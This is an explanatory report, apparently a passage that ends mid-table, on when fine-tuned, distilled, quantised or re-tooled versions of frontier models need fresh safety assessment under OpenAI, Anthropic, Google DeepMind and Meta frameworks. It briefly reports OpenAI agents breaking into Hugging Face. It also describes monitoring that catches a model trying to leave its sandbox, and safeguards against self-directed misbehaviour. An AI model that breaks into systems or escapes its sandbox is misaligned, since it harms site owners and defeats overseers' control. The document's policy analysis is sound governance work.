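# When fine-tuned and distilled product versions of frontier AI models need a fresh safety assessment

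## How product versions are made and what a safety framework asks of them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies train them at great expense. Most people never use the original model, only a version that someone has trained further for programming or office work, shrunk to run on a phone, or connected to a search engine. The people who made that version often work in a different part of the company from those who trained the original.

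Since 2023 the larger developers have also published safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on when it will test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and on what protections it will apply at each level of ability. These policies are fairly clear that the company tests a new flagship model before release, but less clear about the many versions made from it. Whether one of those versions needs testing depends on how it is made and on what the policy requires at each step.

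### From parent to variant

The parent model is the model a developer starts from. A variant is either a model the developer makes from the parent by further training, distillation or compression, or the parent itself released with different tools or safeguards.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues a text. Pre-training sets these weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text, with each error shifting the weights slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the common estimate that pre-training takes 6NT arithmetic operations, or six for each of the model's N weights on each of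 T tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is an old parent model but a convenient example because its training compute is public. It has 175 billion weights. Pre-training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an introduction for engineers that gathers published figures. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.) By the 6NT rule, that corresponds to training on about 300 billion tokens of text.

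Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, people collect examples of good answers and the model learns to produce them. This can change any of the model's weights. When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a little over 0.1% of the compute used for pre-training.

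Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it doesn't need example answers to copy. The model writes attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, the scorer was a second model that had learned to predict which answers people preferred. A product group might instead use a program that checks whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right total. This method takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one pass for the model to write the attempt, another for a frozen copy of the starting model to process it (to check how far training has drifted), and the ordinary training step. If a pass without training uses a third as much compute as a training step, as people usually assume, the total is about 10NT.

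OpenAI's reinforcement learning for InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the computation used for pre-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar proportion for a model trained with about a fifth of GPT-3's computation: roughly 235,000 chip-hours for pre-training and 4,000 for everything it counts as post-training. Post-training therefore took 1.7% as many chip-hours as pre-training, but only about 0.65% as many operations, because chips sit partly idle while a model generates text. We can infer little from either ratio about today's largest reinforcement-learning runs, because the computation grows with every token the model writes and the formula sets no upper limit.

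Inexpensive training can still change a model substantially. Türkoğlu describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained using reinforcement learning with automatic checks on answers and no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training can also reduce some abilities. The preference training that made people like InstructGPT's answers lowered its scores on some standard language tests, including translation. Developers recovered part of the loss by mixing pre-training text back into the training.

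In distillation, a developer trains a second model, called the student and usually smaller, to reproduce the outputs of the first. The first model's weights don't change, and the student has its own weights, which may share nothing with them. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI had trained a student a tenth the size of GPT-3 on three billion tokens generated by GPT-3. Generating the tokens would take about 12 petaflop/s-days and training the student about 4, together less than half a percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. If the student had not been pre-trained and first needed the full 300 billion tokens, that would add another tenth of GPT-3's training compute. The compute needed for distillation therefore varies widely, depending mostly on whether the student has already been pre-trained.

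Quantisation stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 88 at 4 bits, plus some overhead. Each weight changes slightly because it is rounded to the nearest value available at the lower precision. Quantisation need not involve further training, so it takes very little compute compared with training the model. Developers often combine it with fine-tuning. One method, QLoRA, keeps the parent model at 4 bits and trains a small set of added weights. Its inventors used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model in under 48 gigabytes of memory. Türkoğlu reports that the 4-bit version matched 16-bit training on a test of general knowledge, but the inventors did not establish that it equals full fine-tuning in models that large.

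A company can also leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them. It can write different standing instructions, let the model search a collection of documents, give it tools that send mail or run code, or remove a filter. These changes require no training, although each use may take more time and text. Performance can still change a lot. When researchers gave PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model, a few worked examples before each question, its accuracy on mathematics word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. On problems that needed only a single step, the gains were small or negative, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

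### The steps of a safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good source for the general procedure because it sets out each step and names the resulting document. This is version 2, from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In that breach, OpenAI's own agents broke into a site where developers share models.

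A safety framework starts from a threat model, a detailed account of how a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. An area qualifies only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

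The threat model is the basis for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention.

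The next step is the capability assessment. Before deployment, the company runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold is near. If the results leave doubt, it can follow up with slower work, including expert probing, laboratory studies and evaluation by outsiders. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry). If the company intends to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could. Even so, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in use.

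The results go into a Capabilities Report, which an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reads. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. Test scores alone do not determine the conclusion, which OpenAI describes as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the next step is to assess its safeguards, the measures that keep the ability from causing harm. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each to a protection, and gives evidence on how well the protection works and how much risk remains. A company might guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people ask of it, or restricting access to vetted customers. It might guard against a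 model that misbehaves on its own by cutting the model's permissions or having a second system monitor it. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI expects to reuse much of this work from earlier deployments, and says most deployments may need few new safeguards and little additional stress-testing.

The last step is the release decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

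Two releases from late 2026 show the steps in use. In September, OpenAI judged that its new flagship, Astra, met the Critical threshold for cyberattack, the first of its models to do so, and said in *Path to Astra* that this called for stronger safeguards. In November, it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. That month OpenAI also described checks earlier in a model's life. It requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before the model moves from there to the public, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

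Other developers' frameworks differ in form, and OpenAI itself has a second one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. It uses numbered risk tiers instead of High and Critical, adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks, and counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage as severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each capability threshold, what the company itself plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and roadmaps of safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. In a footnote to the industry recommendations, Anthropic notes that a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models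 instead of a new one for each release. The developer would then first have to decide whether an existing analysis covers a new variant.

### A case to carry through

In an invented example, a company trains a flagship model and assesses it in January. It finds that the model is above the High threshold in biology and below it in cyberattack. The company releases the model in a chat application, with a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions.

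In April the company's office-software group, which has its own managers and launch calendar, takes a copy of the flagship model. It fine-tunes the copy on several hundred thousand letters, slide decks and spreadsheets, then applies reinforcement learning to tasks a program can mark, such as whether a macro (a small script inside a spreadsheet) runs and produces the right figures. It connects the model to customers' mail, calendars and files, and lets it run short scripts. In June it ships the product to every customer with a licence. Nobody was trying to make the model better at biology or at breaking into computers. Does the company need a fresh capability assessment before June?

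Five things settle it.

1. Whether the framework covers this version at all. OpenAI, for instance, applies its framework to a "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. The office product is certainly a new deployment. Whether it has that chance is open to argument.

2. How much its capability changed. The group wanted better spreadsheets, but writing macros is programming, and tests of cyberattack ability draw on programming skill. The comparison could be with the January flagship or with some earlier model, and the choice affects the answer.

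3. Whether the parent's assessment carries over. The laboratory tested the January weights with the tools it had in January. To rely on those results in June, somebody has to argue that they still describe the model the customers will get. How far under the cyber threshold the flagship came in January bears on how easy that argument is.

4. Whether the deployment changed. Had the group left the weights untouched, the product would still read strangers' mail and run code, which the chat application did not. The biology filter belongs to the chat application too, so the office product has one only if the group puts it there.

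5. Who decides. The office group knows what it changed, and the laboratory knows what its tests measured. One of them, or somebody with authority over both, has to say whether the product needs a new assessment, and has to hear about the launch early enough for the answer to affect it.

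## What the framework texts count as a covered model

Whether the office product in the example needs testing before June depends first on whether the company's framework covers it. A covered model is a model, system or release to which a framework's duties apply, and developers define this differently. OpenAI covers releases that might be dangerous in a way it hasn't already dealt with. Anthropic covers everything it has on public release, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Google DeepMind and Meta say their frameworks are for "frontier" or "most advanced" models, so coverage depends largely on which models fit those terms.

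METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Seven of the twelve titles contain the word "frontier". The frameworks change quickly, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions METR listed.

### OpenAI covers deployments

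OpenAI's scope clause applies when the company is releasing something new or changed, the release has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks associated with that threshold.

Because of the condition about existing reports, the general clause is strictest for variants of models just under a threshold, and it covers fewer releases as OpenAI writes more reports. If a model is past the High threshold in biology and its Safeguards Report also holds for a new variant, the variant could be considerably better at biology than its parent and still fall outside the clause, as long as it has no plausible chance of reaching Critical. If the parent is just short of High, there may be no such report, and a small improvement could bring the variant under the clause. Exempting variants this way is reasonable if the protections work equally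 well across the whole range between High and Critical, but less so if OpenAI tested them only at the parent's level of skill, because an answer that gets past a filter does more harm when it comes from a stronger model.

OpenAI's framework lists four examples of covered deployments. One is every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3. The scope section sets no threshold for training compute or benchmark rank, so these two models are its only guide to what "frontier" means.

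Another example is any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. An agentic system plans and acts through tools instead of only answering questions. Because this example applies to the model together with its tools, one product could be covered while another with identical weights is not.

A significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions also counts if it means the old Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI mentions releasing the weights, adding significant features and enabling fine-tuning. In a list of deployment conditions, "enabling fine-tuning" more naturally means letting customers tune the model than OpenAI tuning a model for one of its own products. Letting customers tune the model could give an attacker a way to train the refusals out.

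The example closest to most product versions is "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The word "unexpectedly" makes this difficult to apply, because a company has to test a model to find an increase it didn't expect. It probably will, since product teams usually compare a new version with the old one before launch, and a jump in coding scores would be a warning. But ordinary product tests may reveal very little about biology. If a company waits for a surprise before running its dangerous-capability tests, it will miss any increase that its other tests don't detect.

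"Unexpectedly" also excludes increases that the company expected. If OpenAI distils a much stronger parent into a small model to replace last year's small model, the gain is large but planned, so the distilled-model example doesn't cover it. The general clause could still cover it if the gain gives the small model a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

These four are only examples, so a variant that matches none of them can still fall under the general clause. None of them explicitly covers a model that OpenAI itself has fine-tuned or quantised, although one could call such a model an incremental update. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning and quantisation only in a footnote about relying on a parent model's result.

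OpenAI also uses several words for the unit being assessed. The scope clause refers to deployments, the testing rule that follows it to "every covered model", and the rules on safeguards to "covered systems". The difference hardly matters for a flagship, whose model, system and deployment arrive together, but it matters for variants. A company that puts one set of weights into a chat application and then an office suite has one model, two systems and two deployments. The office suite counts as new if the unit is the deployment, but has already been tested if the unit is the model. Counting by deployment seems the better reading, because the scope clause and the example about changed conditions both support it. If a case is still unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

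If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI also picks a checkpoint and applies the framework to it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

Outsiders may never find out that the framework covered a particular variant. OpenAI commits to publishing results for "major deployments", so a minor version could go through all the automated tests without a public report. The lack of a system card for a product version is therefore weak evidence that nobody tested it.

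### The rewrite, and rules for training runs

OpenAI may soon replace its *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework's thresholds to judge Astra. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it said it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by early November, as OpenAI's *Safety* news page didn't list one among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

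OpenAI has meanwhile introduced rules that use a different unit, the training run. According to Constantin, it now requires close monitoring of all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, a model that came before Astra. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, and the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything concerning. This uses about 20% extra compute. Since 7 August, the same monitoring has applied whenever Astra uses tools. In its September post, OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

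This could affect product versions substantially. Product groups often use reinforcement learning to improve a model at their own tasks, and the monitoring rule as Constantin describes it has no exception for small or narrow runs. A group using it to tune a Sol-level model on spreadsheets would fall under the rule on the first day of training, long before anyone asked whether the launch was a covered deployment.

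Monitoring a run is not a capability assessment, though. It can reveal that a model is trying to get out of its sandbox, but not how much the finished model would help a novice who wanted to make a pathogen. Constantin's description also doesn't cover variants made by supervised fine-tuning or quantisation alone.

The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November are broader in that they cover a model's access as well as its capabilities. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient for both. Many product versions differ from their parent models in what they can access. If a product group's version has to pass through the stages as a separate model, the review would cover a new connection to customers' mail even if the weights were unchanged. If the group starts from a model that has already been publicly released, it is less clear that the new version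 has to be reviewed.

### Anthropic covers its whole public range

Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Risk Report covers the risks of Anthropic's models and actions on a particular date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must include all models publicly deployed on that date, whether or not they might plausibly reach a threshold. This includes fine-tuned, distilled and compressed versions, although the scope clause does not name those methods.

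The report includes an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. Misalignment here means a model working towards something its developers didn't intend. At a minimum, Anthropic includes any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk across "all our deployed models", which is somewhat broader than the policy itself provides for.

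Covering the whole range has an advantage over OpenAI's approach, because a developer can't leave out a public version by calling it minor and doesn't have to guess how capable it is before deciding whether to assess it. Anthropic used to have a narrower rule. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A version of Opus 4.5 for office work that was about as capable as its parent would not have needed a sabotage report under that rule, but a Risk Report has to cover it.

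A version that is in scope may not get its own analysis. Anthropic says it will assess each model in scope, but will probably analyse similar models together to avoid redundancy, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". It doesn't define "similar". Two models might be similar because one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because they get similar scores on dangerous-capability tests, or because customers use them in the same way. A coding version fine-tuned from a parent model could still differ considerably from it in its ability to break into computers.

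It is also unclear how much evidence a group of models can share. The policy requires evaluations and results "for each in-scope model", but its sentence on grouping refers to analysis. On a strict reading, Anthropic tests every model in the group and then writes one argument covering them all. On a looser reading, it tests the strongest model and argues that the others are no more dangerous, so a variant could rely on its parent's results. The strict reading fits the wording better, but the looser one fits the stated purpose of avoiding redundancy, because running the tests is probably most of the work.

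Timing is the larger weakness. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it released a version the day after one report's coverage date, the version could take about seven months to appear in a report, because the current report could take up to 30 days to come out and the next up to six months more. If Anthropic withdrew the version before the next coverage date, no Risk Report would have to cover it. The policy closes this gap for internal models, since each report also reviews decisions to deploy in-scope models internally between reports. It has no matching provision for public models that Anthropic releases and withdraws between coverage dates.

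Anthropic publishes an analysis outside the regular cycle when it publicly deploys a model it determines is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. This is a high bar for a variant, which must be significantly more capable than every one of those models, not just its own parent. A small model with twice its predecessor's abilities would not qualify if the already analysed flagship was more capable.

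The policy also mentions system cards, which can accompany a release, but has no rule for when a version needs one. So the Risk Report will certainly cover a public variant eventually, but the policy is much less definite about what has to happen before launch.

The word "model" also leaves some room for argument. Anthropic defines "in-scope models" and "highly capable" models but not "model" itself. If a company connects existing weights to a customer's files, it is debatable whether it has deployed a second model or the same one in a second place. Either way, the report covers the weights, but the new access might get no separate analysis unless somebody treats it as a change in risk.

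### What makes a model frontier

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, opens by saying that its protocols address severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". It centres on capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, according to a note added to an older announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. If so, Google DeepMind probably also decides internally which versions count as frontier.

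Meta replaced its *Frontier AI Framework* in the same month. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents an updated *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* alongside a safety report on Meta's new model, Muse Spark. Meta says the framework defines threat models, evaluation protocols and deployment thresholds for "our most advanced models". Meta tested Muse Spark before and after applying safety mitigations.

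These passages describe purpose, so they are poor evidence about whether Google or Meta tests its smaller versions. They do show a problem with defining scope as a company's "most advanced" models. The phrase compares a model with the company's other models, so a smaller version of a flagship will almost never qualify, even when it is more capable than the flagship of two years earlier, which the company may have tested at length.

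A developer could define "frontier" more precisely by training compute. Anyone with access to the training records could easily check the figure, but someone has to decide which training counts. A threshold that counted only the new training would miss most variants like InstructGPT, which added very little to GPT-3's total. If the parent model's training also counted, every fine-tuned copy of a frontier model would be a frontier model too, as would every 4-bit version made for a laptop. Distillation is even harder to handle, because part of the student model's ability comes from compute the developer used on a different model.

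OpenAI has another reason to be wary of training size as a measure, since it observes that advances in reasoning now unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Anthropic has also moved away from compute. Its 2024 policy made growth in training compute one of the triggers for a full assessment, but the current scope clause has no figure for compute growth.

Benchmark rank would handle distillation better, since a strong student model would rank highly whatever it cost to train. But a model's rank can fall when a competitor releases a better one, even if its own capabilities haven't changed. The thresholds in these frameworks are mostly about what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and a lower rank doesn't reduce that risk.

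The remaining option is the developer's own designation, which is roughly what OpenAI's examples and Meta's phrase describe. It is flexible and lets a company use what it knows about a model that outsiders don't. But it also lets the company leave out a product version without breaking any rule an outsider could cite. OpenAI's general clause is better than its "frontier" example in this respect because it requires a judgement about danger instead of status, but somebody has to make that judgement before there are any test results.

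The table compares the duties themselves, because a single company can have several with different boundaries.

| Duty | Unit | Modified versions named | What brings a model in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: capability tests before release | A new or updated deployment | Distilled models and incremental updates; fine-tuned and quantised models in a footnote | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing report deals with; "frontier" by example |
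| OpenAI: monitoring of training, as Constantin reports it | A reinforcement-learning run | None | Capability at or above Sol's |
| Anthropic: periodic Risk Report | The whole public range and some internal models | None, but similar models can share an analysis | Public release on the coverage date; for internal models, Anthropic's own determination |
| Anthropic: analysis outside the cycle, public models | A single model | None | Anthropic's determination that it is significantly more capable than all those already analysed |
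| Google DeepMind: statement of purpose | Frontier AI models | None | "High-impact capabilities" |
| Meta: the company's description | Its "most advanced models" | None | Standing within Meta's own range |

### The office product under each text

The invented flagship is above High in biology and below it in cyberattack, so OpenAI's clause raises a different issue in each area. In biology, the office product clearly has a plausible chance of reaching High, since its parent is already there, so the framework covers the launch unless the existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. The company wrote that report for the chat application, where a filter blocks dangerous questions. If the office product has the same filter, and it works as well on a long attachment as on a chat message, the report may still be good enough. Without the filter, the framework covers the launch, even though nobody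 has tried to change what the model knows about biology.

The company has no Safeguards Report for cyberattack because the flagship never crossed the High threshold. Coverage therefore depends on how likely the new training and tools are to take the product over it. OpenAI defines High as the ability to automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or to automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Training on spreadsheet macros seems a long way from either. If the flagship fell well short in January, the office group could fairly argue that the product has no plausible chance of reaching High. If it only just fell short, that argument is weak, since "plausible" is a low standard and the group has been training the model to program. So the framework covers the June launch unless the group has both a working biology filter and a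 comfortable margin below the cyberattack threshold.

OpenAI's monitoring rule would apply earlier. If the flagship was at or above Sol's level, the group would have needed monitoring for its reinforcement learning in April.

Anthropic's policy has a simpler coverage rule, but it is less useful for a product launched in June. The product is in scope if it is publicly available on a coverage date. If it launched on 2 June, just after a coverage date of 1 June, the first Risk Report to include it might not appear until around the end of the year. Anthropic would have to produce a separate analysis sooner only if it judged the product significantly more capable than everything it had already analysed, and a tuned copy of the flagship probably wouldn't be. The Risk Report might then cover the product and its parent in the same analysis.

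The analysis might also leave out cyberattack, the ability that the office group came closest to improving. Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and cyberattack has no threshold of its own. A Risk Report has to address those threats and can address others, so the company could discuss the macro training but wouldn't have to.

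However, the connection to mail and files could matter more under Anthropic's policy than under a test of ability alone. The policy's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much sensitive material it can reach. Giving a model more access can therefore move it closer to the threshold even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, and later in governments and other high-stakes settings, so an office assistant for a defence ministry would be much more likely to meet it than one for a retail chain.

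The phrases that Google DeepMind and Meta use may or may not cover the office product. If "frontier" and "advanced" describe ability, the product is covered, because its abilities are close to the flagship's. But those words may refer only to the one model at the top of the range, which would exclude a product built on that model.

Suppose the group had instead distilled the flagship into a small model that drafts letters on a phone. This model would not be among the company's most advanced, but Anthropic's policy would still cover it once it was public. OpenAI's would cover it only if somebody thought it might reach a threshold, and nobody may think to check a model so small and limited in purpose.

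## How large a capability change has to be

Some duties in these frameworks apply only if a model has become more capable. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update or a distilled model if its capability has risen unexpectedly, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. To apply either rule to the office product, somebody has to choose what to measure, which earlier model to compare it with (the reference model), and how large a difference matters. The early frameworks used numbers for at least part of this, but the current ones mostly leave it to the company's judgement.

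### The numerical triggers

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) said it would run its dangerous-capability tests as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The doubling was an example, so a smaller change could also call for tests. OpenAI didn't specify which model to measure the doubling from, but the last version it had tested is the natural starting point because it also ran the tests during training.

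Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a wider interval. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic's trigger was more detailed. Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to establish whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. If it wasn't, no further testing was necessary. A model met the standard if automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed a gain of at least 4 times in effective compute, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, including better prompting and better software around the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of implementing the policy, could order a comprehensive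 assessment in other cases.

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives the example of a developer that uses 3 times the compute and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so version 2.2 defined effective compute by a model's performance. A K-fold increase meant that a pre-trained model did as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have done with K times its training compute.

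Some invented figures show how the conversion works. Suppose that among a company's older models, each doubling of training compute cut the error rate on a set of coding tasks by 5%. If a new model's error rate is R times the baseline's, its effective compute has grown by a factor of

K = 2^(ln R / ln 0.95)

Two doublings leave 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the original errors, so a new model with 9.75% fewer errors counts as a fourfold increase, whatever the company spent on it. If the true reduction is 9.75% but the tests measure 8.75%, the formula gives about 3.4 and the model doesn't meet the standard, so a measurement error of one percentage point can determine whether a model gets a comprehensive assessment.

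Product versions are especially hard to measure this way. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, but a fine-tuned version gains its new skills afterwards. Counting only the added computation wouldn't work either, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its large gain in mathematics through reinforcement learning alone. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no precise metric for improvements after pre-training, and used calendar time instead.

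Calendar time is easy to check but doesn't measure how much a model has changed. In the invented example, the flagship was assessed in January and the office product ships in June, about five months later. Version 2.2 wouldn't need a comprehensive assessment before launch unless its effective compute had grown fourfold or the officer intervened. If the launch slipped to August, the six-month rule would require one, even if the office group spent the extra two months only redesigning menus.

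A fixed interval also allows more change when progress speeds up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six months allows about as much improvement as a year did before.

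### Why the companies dropped the numbers

Anthropic first loosened its trigger in October 2024, when it extended the interval for post-training improvements from three months to six. It had just finished a round of evaluations three days late, and said the delay had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better. It also found that the three-month interval made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. This argument is reasonable for a flagship model, where a rushed test could miss a dangerous ability, but weaker for a product version that would otherwise get no test.

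In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a capability threshold. It said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. In one area, it hadn't explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but said precise predictions might become necessary later.

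Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, removed the 4-times compute trigger but kept a regular schedule. Anthropic now published Risk Reports every three to six months. Between reports, it would publish a discussion of any new public model that it judged "significantly more capable" than the models in the latest report. This publication replaced the full round of testing that a large enough change had led to under version 2.2.

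Anthropic explained in the new policy that AI was developing too quickly to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. Its assessments already depended heavily on judgement. Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out that a model had passed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

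Anthropic has also had to clarify twice what a number it kept applies to. Version 3.0 set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. In July it revised the threshold again, because AI tools might be speeding up research a great deal while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold.

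OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in April 2025. It doesn't mention the rule among the twelve key changes it lists in the change log for version 2. The closest thing to a reason it gives is that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training and release them more often. It concluded that it needed automated evaluations that could keep up. A trigger based on a doubling of compute could easily miss such improvements.

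Version 2 instead uses "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" for updates and distilled models, and a "substantial increase in the capability frontier" for agentic systems. It sets no numerical threshold for either. Updates and distilled models are now compared with what the company expected, so a team that makes no forecast can't easily apply the rule.

OpenAI still uses numbers, but to judge how close a model is to being dangerous rather than how much it has changed. It sets warning scores in advance for its automated tests and calls them "indicative thresholds". This approach is more useful for most variants, because how much a model can improve before becoming dangerous depends on how far below the threshold it starts. Anthropic allowed for this in version 2.2. If a model was barely under a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4-times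 increase until stronger protections were ready.

The table compares the wording at the two companies.

| Text | What it measures | Reference | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta | Effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Not specified | More than 2 times, as one example |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Effective compute on relevant tests, or calendar time | The last model to get a comprehensive assessment | 4 times, or six months |
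| OpenAI, version 2 | Capability of updates and distilled models | The company's expectations | "Unexpectedly significant" |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Capability | Models in the latest Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | "Significantly more capable" |

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than the beta but "underspecified". It objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment. Much the same applies to the move to judging whether a capability change is "significant". If a company decides that a 30% gain in coding isn't significant, nobody can point to a stated threshold that it crossed.

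Anthropic's old number wasn't easy for outsiders to check either, since the company chose the datasets and weights behind it. It was probably most useful inside the company. Under the current wording, a manager who wants to launch can argue that a change is too small to require a test, whereas the old policy required one once the figure reached 4.

### Small steps add up

The choice of reference model matters most when a company updates a product often. In a hypothetical example, a company comprehensively assesses a model and then releases a series of updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The company must run another comprehensive assessment when an update reaches 4 times the reference model's effective compute.

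If each release is compared with the previous one, the ratio is always 1.5 and no update triggers an assessment. After ten updates, the model has about 58 times the effective compute of the one the company assessed.

If the reference is the last assessed model, the increases multiply:

| Update | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 |
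| Second | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Third | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 5.1 |

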